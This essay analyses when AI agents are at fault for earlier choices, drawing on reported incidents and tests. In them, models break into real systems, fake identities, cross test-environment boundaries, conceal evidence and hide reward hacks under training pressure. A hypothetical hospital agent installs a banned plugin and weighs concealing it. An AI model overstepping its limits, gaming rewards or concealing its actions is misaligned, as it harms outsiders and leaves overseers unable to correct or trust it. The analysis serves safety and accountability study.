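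UK AISI used a more artificial version of the method earlier in the year. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, the institute gave four Claude models safety research to carry out and a credible opportunity to undermine it quietly. None did so unprompted. In a second set of tests, the researchers supplied a record in which the work was already partly sabotaged and checked whether the model continued the sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of coding assistants, also found no confirmed sabotage.

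In this technique, called prefill, researchers fill in text or actions that the model appears to have produced. This lets them study the later act on its own. If a model behaves well from a clean start but continues sabotage that it finds in its own record, then a bad start is dangerous whoever made it. But the model did not choose that start, so continuing from it cannot show prior fault, just as a forged name on a gang's membership list cannot show that a man was at fault for joining.

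A proper test of prior fault would keep the bad position the same and change only its cause. The backup might be missing because the agent deleted it, because another agent did, or because a disk failed. If the agent behaved equally badly in all three cases, its earlier choice would matter less for predicting its behaviour than the pressure it was under. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

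### Would this happen in ordinary use?

Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models are clearly better, but these rates don't estimate how often they would misbehave in real work, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke them and, in every harmful run, the model correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake.

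Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where the model's usual safeguards are on and nobody is asking it to carry out a cyberattack. The July incident gives some reason for caution about the models themselves. The UK runs included attempts to hide evidence and to work with other agents, neither of which Anthropic had found in its own four cases. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate its incidents, and UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR.

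Some evidence comes from outside cybersecurity. Anthropic gave models software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking through the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. These tasks are closer to what a business might ask of an agent, such as moving a database, though the researchers still designed them to be impossible within the boundary.

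Similar behaviour appeared in Mythos 5's training. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while treating reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that required operating websites and applications. Some of the tasks were faulty and had no solution, so the model tried other things, including making up data and guessing large numbers of passwords.

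## When is the earlier step the agent's own fault?

An agent that deletes the only backup of a company's records has helped to cause any emergency that follows, but it isn't necessarily at fault. Human rules on prior fault mostly depend on whether the person had a real choice earlier on, and whether they foresaw, or should have foreseen, where it might lead. They also assume that the same person made the earlier choice and committed the later offence, as when a man joins a gang and later robs a shop. This is less safe to assume of an AI agent, which can lose its memory or hand over to another agent halfway through a task. Applying these conditions to AI agents requires inference, though some of the facts come from experiments.

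### Did the agent have another option?

The agent that was moving customer records deleted the backup because it was short of disk space. It could have asked for more space, or stopped and reported the problem. Either would have been within its instructions, so it had a real choice. A deadline would not change that, because finishing late is usually better than risking the only spare copy of the records.

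Stopping is nearly always a permitted alternative, provided the people who set up the task made it possible. The early version of Opus 4.6 that had broken its own target tried to quit, but the command failed. It could presumably have kept reporting that the target was unreachable until its token budget ran out, though this was a much worse option than the exit its testers had meant to give it.

Anthropic also examined how its internal research model behaved when it had no way to abandon its task. When researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real systems alone in every replay, but it always went looking for a simulated target instead of giving up. Anthropic thinks this drive to finish, combined with the inability to quit, would have left the model prone to mistaking another real system for a simulated one. The same model quit readily when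 its instructions let it stop without a penalty, so its designers could have made quitting much easier.

The earlier step must also have looked wrong, or at least risky, at the time. Mythos 5 got the idea for its malicious package from a document in the exercise, which said that a fictional user regularly installed a package whose name nobody had yet registered. Anthropic is unsure whether exploiting this was the intended solution, but finds it plausible. Up to that point, the agent had seen no sign that its plan was wrong or risky. Its fault began when it saw signs that the public software site was real and carried on.

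Rerunning a model from the moment of choice can show whether it ever acts differently, but variation alone is weak evidence of control. Models usually produce text partly at random, so an agent might delete a backup in half its reruns and spare it in the rest for no reason. A change in behaviour is stronger evidence if it happens for a good reason. Opus 4.7 stopped engaging with a real company's system when the operator told it that access was prohibited, so it was capable of stopping.

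### What should the agent have foreseen?

The agent could hardly have missed the risk that the transfer would fail, since that risk is why the company wanted a backup. Whether the agent should have foreseen using the administrator's password is less obvious. The answer depends on how precisely we describe what has to be foreseeable, as in Vargas's example of Jeff. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the agent could have foreseen being left with no permitted way to save the records. This test doesn't require the agent to predict how it would respond to being in that position.

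Models' predictions about their own conduct are unreliable. Researchers asked Anthropic's internal model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 cases it continued the task, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by doing less than it had planned.

An objective test also needs a standard of ability. Lord Bingham's version starts from what the defendant actually knew, and courts can then assume that most adults are about equally good at seeing obvious dangers. AI models differ far more in this ability, so an evaluator has to decide whether to judge a model by what it could have foreseen or by what a competent agent would have foreseen in the same job.

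The competent-agent standard is closer to what a customer would want, but under it a weak model is at fault for lacking abilities nobody gave it. The standard also rises with every new release, so an agent could be judged careless in December for missing something no model would have noticed in January. It seems fairer to judge the agent by what its own model could foresee, and to apply the stricter standard to the people who chose that model for the job. A company that gives a weak model control of its only backup can then be at fault even if the model is not.

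Mythos 5 does badly even on the more lenient standard. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it gave clearly invalid reasons for thinking the software developer was simulated, and did so more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain the mistake. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of its situation in the malicious-package case negligent. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and it did things an exercise was unlikely to require, such as searching for cryptocurrency.

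The internal model did run tests, and it used about 50,000 tokens, or fragments of text, on the question. It still reached the wrong conclusion, and did so again in 75% of replays. When researchers suggested that it had been biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer, and in 28% of them it reversed its conclusion about the internet. Its effort makes it less careless than Mythos 5, but its answers to the researchers show that it could have noticed the bias sooner.

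### Questioning a fresh copy

Researchers can test foresight by returning to the moment of the earlier choice and questioning fresh copies of the model. For the deleted backup, the test might work like this:

1. Cut off the record just before the deletion, so that nothing in it reveals what happened next.
2. Give the record to many fresh copies of the same version of the model, with the same instructions and tools.
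3. Ask some copies an open question, such as what could go wrong if they delete the file.
4. Ask others directly whether deleting it could leave them with no permitted way to save the records.
5. Let the rest continue without a question, and check how often they delete the file and whether their reasoning mentions the risk.

A model that names the risk in response to the open question could clearly have foreseen it. A model's answer to the direct question is weaker evidence because the question supplies the idea. In its own questioning, Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a question about whether the model was connected to the real internet.

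The copies that continue without a question show whether the model tends to consider the risk unprompted. Opus 4.7 could acknowledge when asked that nobody had authorised its attack, but its unprompted reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. Its failure to consider a problem it could recognise is very close to what lawyers mean by negligence.

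As with the earlier replays, none of this shows what the original agent considered. The only evidence of that is the agent's own record, which may be incomplete because models do not write down everything that affects their choices.

### Is it still the same agent?

A man who joins a gang and later forgets about it is still the man who joined. Whether an AI agent is still the same agent is harder to say. Sharing an underlying model is not enough, because that model may be running thousands of other tasks, and nobody would blame one copy for deleting a backup when another copy did it. For prior fault, the most natural unit is a single run, meaning one agent's continuous work on one task.

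Memory compression complicates even a single run. When Anthropic paused Mythos 5's record to ask about possible real-world effects, the share of answers acknowledging such effects at first fluctuated between roughly 5% and 25%. It fell abruptly to almost zero after the first compression, then jumped to about 40% after the second. The timing suggests that the summaries changed how the model answered questions about its situation.

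If the summary of the database job records that the agent deleted the backup, the agent that continues from that summary inherits the problem and knows how it arose, so there is little reason to treat it as a different agent. If the summary leaves out the deletion, the agent may reasonably assume that a disk failed. The earlier fault is still part of the run's history, but the agent can no longer take it into account. If the agent wrote the summary itself, leaving out an inconvenient fact may be a separate fault.

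Handing the task to another agent is more like replacing an employee. The new agent is not at fault for deleting the backup, because it didn't delete it, even if it is a copy of the same model and would probably have done the same. We do not convict a man of joining a gang because he would have joined if someone had asked. The new agent can still be at fault for what it does next, as the later agents in the UK tests may have been when they used the false GitHub accounts.

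A new agent may also find it easier to recognise the old one's mistakes. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 records from other models, both models acknowledged in nearly every answer that the reasoning was biased. Anthropic warns that the two models might be less forthright about their own actions.

An update during a long job resembles a handover, even if the agent keeps its name, accounts and notes. The new version may have different tendencies, and it did not make the earlier choice. An evaluator who blames "the agent" for the deletion is blaming a role that more than one version has filled. The company that runs the agent stays the same throughout, so it is a more stable place to look for prior fault.

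### An agent does not choose its training

Suppose the agent deleted the backup because its training had made it care too much about finishing. It did not choose that training. If we trace the password login back to the deletion, and the deletion back to a disposition a developer produced, stopping at the agent may seem arbitrary.

We know more about how a developer can weaken these dispositions than about how a model acquires them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is meant to make a model respect its developer's intentions and limits, may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Anthropic looked for the origin of biased reasoning in its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series and found no single cause. It found examples during training, but these did not become more common as training went on, which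 suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding them. More alignment training reduced the problem.

The closest human case is someone with a coercive upbringing. For example, a father beats his son whenever the boy refuses to steal. At 20, the son joins a gang without much thought, and the gang later forces him to rob a shop. Many people would blame him less for joining than they would blame a man from a gentle home. Ongwen's lawyers made a more extreme version of this argument about his childhood in a rebel army.

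One reply is that nobody chooses what shapes their character. The man from the gentle home did not choose his parents or temperament either. If an unchosen disposition were enough to remove fault, nobody would be at fault for anything, and the law would have to excuse the father as well as the son.

This reply is right that the absence of choice cannot be enough, but training still differs from upbringing. A developer shapes a model on purpose, tests the result and can retrain it, with far more control than any parent has. The young man has also had some chance to meet other people and reconsider how he lives, while a model usually starts each new task with the same dispositions, whatever happened in the last one.

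What the person can still do after their upbringing, or the model after its training, matters more. A harsh childhood is most persuasive as an excuse when it has damaged someone's ability to imagine or take another course. Likewise, a model that training has left unable to consider stopping did not really have a choice. If it stops when given a good reason, as Opus 4.7 did, its training explains the fault but does not remove it. Either way, the developer may also be at fault, as the father would be.

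### The fault of the people who set up the task

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that the prior fault worth finding is human. The testers have supplied much of the evidence for that view. UK AISI admits that several of its own earlier decisions contributed to the July incident:

- It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved, although its other evaluations had finer controls.
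- It gave no instruction against exploiting that access or manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one.
- It misconfigured the task prompts that made some runs look impossible.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security system caught the incident when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

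According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), one outside partner built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's cases. None of the prompts specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack. Anthropic had some warning of how its models might behave, because it had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness. In one business test, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing after calling it unethical. But Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

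The people involved meet the conditions for prior fault more easily than the agents do. They had time to consider alternatives, and nobody doubts that they are the same people or organisations as before. Foresight is more debatable. UK AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, but an objective test would depend on whether it should have expected a capable agent to misuse an open connection.

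Their best defence is that they took the risk for a good purpose. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, and Anthropic calculates that the filters it puts on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. That purpose justifies removing the filters in a closed system, but it is a much weaker justification for removing them with an open connection and no dedicated monitoring.

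### Tracing fault through an AI system

Human fault is also the only kind a court can currently act on. American law treats an AI system as property, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that an AI agent cannot have the guilty mind that criminal law requires. He discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill the Queen with a crossbow after a chatbot encouraged him. A human friend who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge accepted that the chatbot's words contributed to the crime but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

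This can leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The agent cannot stand trial, its developer could not predict exactly what it would do, and the user asked for something harmless. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the agents.

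Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the AI system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the goals it pursued as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then trace how the developer, anyone who adapted the model, the business that deployed it and the user each contributed to the harm.

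In the database case, a court would check whether the agent had predicted the loss of the records and whether anything in the system could have blocked the deletion. A prediction in the agent's private reasoning would suggest that the danger was foreseeable, because the company could have asked the model about it before giving it the job. It would not prove that anyone at the company actually foresaw the loss.

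Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, uses a form of tracing much closer to the rules on prior fault. Like the drunk driver, people who delegate a task to a machine may lack control when it causes harm, but they controlled the decision to delegate.

One of Porter's examples is a care-home robot that learns how each resident likes to be lifted. A resident, Tom, expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Although nobody foresaw that combination, Porter would still trace responsibility to whoever decided to use the robot in the home and to those who designed and approved it. They deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not morally justify the risk. A manager who carefully chose it to spare staff and residents from injury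 might therefore be responsible without being blameworthy.

This approach requires even less foresight than *Hasan*, because people can be answerable for harms they had no reason to expect. That seems acceptable when the result is a duty to explain or pay compensation, but it would be much harder to defend as a basis for prison. Krook nevertheless proposes strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for users who expose others to commonly known risks. He would reserve offences requiring intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

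### Does blaming the agent let people off?

After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to Matplotlib, a code library, the agent published an article attacking him personally. The agent's operator later contacted him anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering". He argues that every agent should have defined permissions and a named human owner who can switch it off and must answer for what it does, even when it exceeds those permissions.

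Schiavi is right to worry, because the owner who offered "little oversight" as an excuse was admitting prior fault. But he argues mainly against making agents legal persons, and an evaluator can find an agent at fault without giving it any legal status. The owner also remains answerable, unless we treat blame as a fixed amount to divide between owner and agent. We don't treat blame that way with people, since a court can convict both the gang leader who ordered a robbery and the man who willingly carried it out.

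The organisations involved in the 2026 incidents also accept that more than one thing went wrong. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented its incidents, but also says that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and investigates the model's failings separately.

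Some human mistakes reduce the agent's fault. A missing instruction makes it harder to foresee that a step is wrong, and a broken exit command takes away the best alternative. A faulty prompt that makes a task look impossible has some of both effects. Switching off a filter or failing to monitor a run doesn't reduce the agent's fault, because it removes an obstacle without giving the agent any reason to attack an outsider. Similarly, a burglar can't blame the householder for forgetting to set the alarm, although the lapse may affect the householder's insurance claim.

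## Should the agent lose its excuse, and what would follow?

Imagine a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies and direct its porters. The agent's instructions forbid it to install any plugin that the IT department has not vetted. During a busy week, it finds a free plugin for planning delivery routes and installs it without asking. Deliveries speed up, but the plugin gives its operator, a stranger to the hospital, access to the hospital's network. Two weeks later, the operator threatens to disable the patient monitors on one ward unless the agent hands over the payroll data for 4,000 staff within two minutes, and the agent complies.

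Assume that the operator could have carried out the threat, that patients might have died, and that nobody could have shut him out in time. A human clerk who handed over the data would then have a good plea of duress, if we set aside the clerk's earlier decision to install the plugin. An AI agent may never qualify for duress, but we can assume for now that it does, to see how installing the plugin would affect its defence.

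### What the agent foresaw

The table treats the agent as a person charged with deliberately disclosing confidential data, an offence that requires more than carelessness. The results are inferences, because no court seems to have applied any of these rules to software.

| What the agent foresaw when it installed the plugin | *Hasan* | Model Penal Code | Australian federal code | Robinson's proposal |
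|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted the threat, as cover for leaking the data | Loses the defence | Loses the defence if the threat was probable | Probably loses the defence | Keeps the defence for the handover, but is guilty of deliberate disclosure for installing the plugin |
| It realised that the operator would probably force it to leak data | Loses the defence | Loses the defence | Keeps the defence | Guilty only of reckless disclosure, if that is an offence |
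| It saw a small but unjustified risk of this | Loses the defence | Keeps the defence, because the threat was not probable | Keeps the defence | Guilty only of reckless disclosure, if that is an offence |
| It foresaw nothing, but should have | Loses the defence | Keeps the defence | Keeps the defence | Guilty only of negligent disclosure, if that is an offence |
| It had no reason to foresee a threat | Keeps the defence | Keeps the defence | Keeps the defence | Not guilty |

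Under *Hasan*, the agent loses the defence unless it had no reason to expect threats. Under the Australian code, by contrast, the defence depends on why the agent was dealing with the operator. It only wanted faster deliveries, so it keeps the defence even if it expected him to coerce it. Robinson's proposal makes the finest distinctions, but it leaves the same gap as in the robbery cases. If the only crime is deliberate disclosure, an agent that knowingly took a serious risk has committed no crime.

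The ban on unvetted plugins helps show where the agent belongs in the table. Hospitals ban such plugins because they can be hostile, so the agent should have expected that this one might steal data. It is less clear that the agent should have expected a threat to patients, but criminals have often attacked hospital computers for ransom, and a capable model would know that. Questioning fresh copies of the model about the installation would help settle whether the agent should have foreseen such a threat.

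The agent's conduct over the next two weeks matters too. Suppose the agent notices after a few days that the plugin is probing the ward's equipment, but leaves it in place because deliveries are going well. The agent now knows of the danger, and under English law a person can lose the defence of duress by staying involved with criminals as well as by joining them.

### Full exclusion

An evaluator who followed *Hasan* would disregard the threat and mark the agent as if it had given the payroll data away freely. The best argument for this is that some AI agents are very good at finding excuses. Claude Mythos 5 explained away plain evidence that its targets were real, and a model that gets credit for emergencies it helped to cause could learn to see emergencies too readily. Full exclusion removes that incentive. It also spares the evaluator from guessing what the agent foresaw, which is the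 hardest fact to establish.

But an agent that gave up the data to keep the monitors on would get the same mark as one that sold the data. If a developer used those marks in training, the model might learn to refuse the operator's demand and let the monitors shut down. That would be a strange lesson to draw from the use of an unauthorised plugin, because most hospitals would much rather lose payroll data than lose a patient, whoever was to blame for the threat.

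### Separate judgment of each act

The alternative is to mark the agent down for installing the plugin and then judge the handover as though a stranger had installed it. The handover may well have been the right decision, because staff can change their bank details, but a patient whose heart stops unnoticed may die. This approach lets a developer correct only the step that was wrong.

It also reduces the role of luck. Many copies of the same model may have installed unvetted plugins in other hospitals without any operator threatening them. Courts seldom learn of people whose carelessness caused no harm, but a developer can search its records for every such installation and treat them all alike. The mark would then depend on the risk the agent took, not on whether a criminal happened to exploit it.

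The objection is that separate marks can add up to too little. Installing a route planner looks like a minor breach and the handover looks justified, so an evaluator might record one small fault in a run where 4,000 people lost their personal data. Robinson would make the mark for the installation reflect the harm that the agent foresaw or should have foreseen from it. That is sound in principle, but an evaluator who knows how the run ended will find it hard to estimate the original risk fairly. Evaluators could reduce this problem by scoring the installation before they read the rest of the record.

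Even so, separate judgment is the best starting point for AI agents, because an evaluator can give each step its own mark, while a jury has to return a verdict on the offence charged.

### Exclusion unless the agent stops and reports

An aggressor can regain the right to self-defence by withdrawing and saying so. Under a similar rule, the hospital's agent would have to remove the plugin and tell the IT department before any threat arrived to recover its excuse. If it realised the danger only when the operator made his demand, it would instead have to report the handover as soon as it safely could.

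A prompt report could help the hospital far more than any penalty. Nurses could watch the patients directly while engineers disconnected the monitors from the network, and the payroll office could warn staff and their banks. Unlike full exclusion, the rule gives the agent a reason to report promptly even after a serious mistake.

Anthropic already asks outside testers to give models a similar instruction. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it advises them to check a sealed test environment by telling the model to try to break out and to "stop and report if it succeeds in escaping". That model has permission to break out, so it has no fault to admit, but the hospital's agent would have to report something that counts against it.

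A model could learn to write reports that earn leniency but tell people little. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training, partly for this reason, and changed the training tasks. The hospital's agent could similarly send the IT department a vague warning about every piece of software it uses, and the warning about the hostile plugin would be lost among them. A report should therefore count only if it is specific enough to act on, for example by naming the plugin and the systems it can reach.

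The rule also needs an exception for threats meant to prevent reporting. If the operator threatens to turn off the monitors as soon as the agent alerts anyone, a short silence may be the safest choice for the patients, but staying silent for another week after the operator has gone would not be.

### No excuses for AI agents

The last position makes the plugin irrelevant, because it gives the agent no excuse to lose. Some people will favour this because they doubt that software can deserve blame. A better argument is that threats are worth making only against agents that give in. The same model may work in hundreds of hospitals, so if one copy gives in, the operator has good reason to threaten the others. A developer could train all the copies to refuse, which nobody can do with human clerks, and if criminals believed the copies would refuse, they would have little to gain from threatening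 any of them.

However, the policy would work only if criminals believed it. The first few would probably test it, and patients would suffer while the developer proved it was serious. The operator might even turn off some monitors to make his next threat more convincing.

A rule against excuses can still allow justifications. The agent could argue that handing over the data did less harm than refusing. Rejecting that argument too would mean that the agent should protect a payroll file even if someone dies as a result. Even an evaluator who never excuses anything should record why the agent complied, because an agent that gives in to a threat against patients needs different retraining from one that takes a bribe.

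### When does concealment pay?

These positions also affect how much an agent gains by being honest. Suppose the operator has the data and has left. The agent can now tell the hospital's security team what happened, or delete the messages and say nothing. Let *D* be the penalty if it discloses, *C* the penalty if it conceals and somebody finds out, and *p* the chance that somebody does. The expected penalty for concealment is *p* × *C*, so the agent has an incentive to conceal when *D* is greater than *p* × *C*.

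If *D* is 10, *C* is 40 and *p* is 0.2, the expected penalty for concealment is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than *D*. The agent does better by hiding what it did, even though the penalty for getting caught is four times as high. The next table varies these invented numbers.

| Change | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | Conceal |
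| Lower *D* to 6 | 6 | 8 | Disclose |
| Raise *C* to 60 | 10 | 12 | Disclose |
| Raise *p* to 0.3 | 10 | 12 | Disclose |
| Raise *C* to 60, but *p* falls to 0.1 | 10 | 6 | Conceal |

Full exclusion tends to keep *D* high, because the agent would be reporting a breach for which it has no excuse. A rule that restores the excuse after a report lowers *D*, which encourages honesty but also reduces the agent's expected loss from installing the plugin. With the original numbers, an agent that planned to install the plugin and then choose the option with the smaller loss would expect to lose 8. With *D* at 6, it would expect to lose 6. If faster deliveries were worth 7 to the agent, it would have a reason to install the plugin only under the more lenient rule.

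A higher penalty for concealment avoids that problem, but it helps only if the chance of detection stays high enough. The last row shows what happens if the agent gets better at hiding.

Raising *p* is the best remedy because it makes concealment less attractive without lowering the expected penalty for the original breach, but it is difficult. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Its search had missed a set of records, and it discovered a fourth case only in August 2026, about seven months after the event. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. None of those models had tried to hide anything, so an agent that deleted its messages would presumably be harder to catch.

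The agent responds to the chance of detection it expects, which may be quite different from the real one. The Alignment Forum post *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro cheats on a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable its grader is. So at least one model responds to something like *p*, though this is far from showing that it does the calculation.

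### What happened when training put pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives some evidence of how a model's openness can change when training puts pressure on its written reasoning. Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, and checked how often the model mentioned its reward hacks, or shortcuts to a better score.

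During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the total number of hacks, then 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. By this estimate, the hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only slightly, from about 89 to 80.

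Google also had a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer shown to the grader, and the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the visible reasoning caused the decline in such talk, rather than the model simply becoming less talkative during training.

It seems more likely that training gradually favoured solutions that didn't mention shortcuts than that the model worked out how to avoid a penalty. The direction of the result does fit the calculation, because the pressure on the model's reasoning probably meant that mentioning a shortcut was penalized, while an unmentioned one was more likely to go unpunished. But an agent that compared these risks should have stopped mentioning its shortcuts almost entirely, and this model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them.

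The experiment is also an imperfect test of confession, because written reasoning is closer to private notes than to a report, and nobody offered the model a lower penalty for confessing. But it does show the danger of learning about a fault from an agent's own words and then punishing the agent for it. If the hospital's agent wrote "this plugin isn't vetted, but it will save time" and the developer penalised it for that sentence, the next version might install the plugin without writing the sentence. The installation log is a much better basis for the penalty, because it will list the plugin whatever the agent writes.

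Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning because that might teach the model to hide its thinking. In spring 2026, the company found that some runs had trained on reasoning by accident, and it traced the problem to several configuration errors. In April it froze all changes to its main training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It has since added a monitor that looks for attempts to escape from training environments, and modified the monitor to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

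### Why training is not the same as deterrence

Deterrence works on someone who knows about a penalty beforehand and decides whether the crime is worth it. A man who gives up a planned robbery because he fears prison may still want the money just as much. Training doesn't need a warning, because it changes the model after the event so that low-scoring conduct becomes rarer. The finished model may not know that a penalty ever existed.

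This changes the calculation. The formula gives undetected concealment a payoff of zero, but in training the payoff is positive, because the model gets a good score and becomes more likely to do the same thing again. Suppose the hospital's agent installs forbidden plugins in 100 training exercises and hides them, and the grader catches it in 20. The other 80 exercises reinforce both the installing and the hiding. A severe enough penalty in the 20 might outweigh that, but a developer can't count on the model's behavior to reflect the average across all 100.

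Training also affects behaviour in situations that the developer never penalised or rewarded. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on examples of cheating that did only minor harm. Successful cheating then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. In another experiment, the training examples involved no oversight, yet successful cheating that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. These models are old, and the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real hospital. Still, a developer who ignores an agent's installing unvetted plugins because they seldom matter could be encouraging much worse conduct.

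Anthropic published the best-known study of this effect in November 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes how researchers gave an experimental model information about reward hacking, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could cheat on. When it learned to cheat, its scores also worsened on every test of misalignment, including tests of whether it would cooperate with hackers or frame colleagues, although nobody had trained it to do those things. When the researchers later had it work on the code for their own project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

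The researchers also told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which almost eliminated the blatant misalignment. They call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic uses it in training Claude. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for what it understands as cheating learns to be a cheater in general, whereas a model given permission learns only that this task allows a shortcut.

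The model had permission before it acted, so it broke no rule. An excuse applies only after an agent has done something it understood to be forbidden. The study did not test whether forgiving the model afterwards would have helped, and it might not have, because by then the model had already been rewarded for cheating. The result therefore does not show that developers should be generous with excuses.

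If the hospital's agent can complete a training exercise only by using an unvetted plugin, the worst combination is to forbid the plugin and then reward the agent for finishing. The developer should repair the exercise or, failing that, allow the plugin there while keeping the ban in real hospitals.

Penalties can also work if they apply to the act itself. In a comparison run on the same coding tasks, the researchers penalised the hacking, and the model's misalignment scores did not rise. In Google's run, the pressure was on what the model wrote, and silent hacking increased. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they support penalising an agent for an installation that appears in the log rather than for mentioning it.

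After Anthropic's model had learned to cheat, ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left it misaligned on agentic tasks. An agent may therefore give the right answer when asked about unvetted plugins and still install one in the middle of a job.

### What the developers' rules require

Several developers have written down how their models should behave, and these documents cover avoiding a bad position more than being in one. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, Anthropic says it would rather Claude raised concerns before starting a task than abandoned it partway through, because half-finished work can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. Anthropic also wants Claude to stop any rogue behaviour it discovers in itself and to report it without being asked.

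The hospital's agent should have spoken up before it installed the plugin, when doing so would only have caused a delay. Two weeks later, removing the plugin suddenly might leave medicines in the wrong place. The agent should still report the plugin at once, but it may need to keep deliveries running while the IT department takes over.

OpenAI's Model Spec plays a similar role for its models. The late 2025 version requires an agent to stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the people it works for, to limit side effects, and to tell those people about any that matter. The agent broke the first rule by installing the plugin. Even if nobody had banned the plugin, the agent should have looked for side effects like its access to the patient monitors and mentioned them.

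Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. According to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the company's models would have to treat "any conduct violation" as a failure and would never resist correction or shutdown. The first rule addresses the hospital agent's original mistake, which was installing a forbidden plugin. Faster deliveries would not count as a success if the agent had used the plugin to achieve them, so it would have less to gain from installing it.

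Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models could not conceal their actions or expand their own goals, and that any agents they delegate to would have to follow safety limits at least as strict. An agent that followed these rules could not delete the operator's messages or avoid the ban by getting another agent to install the plugin.

The draft has red lines that neither users nor the businesses running a model can override, and one forbids the model to assist a cyberattack. Read literally, that might rule out giving the operator the payroll data, even to keep the monitors on. But the examples Gibson lists, such as exploit code and evasion techniques, suggest that Microsoft was thinking of models that help attackers willingly. The draft would be clearer if it dealt with threats directly. Microsoft has time to add this, because it opened the draft to public consultation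 for six weeks and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

A written duty to report will also have little effect if training rewards silence. Suppose one copy of the hospital's agent reports the plugin and gets a low score, while another says nothing and gets a high score for its fast deliveries. Training on those scores will make the next version of the model more likely to keep quiet, whatever the developer's code requires.
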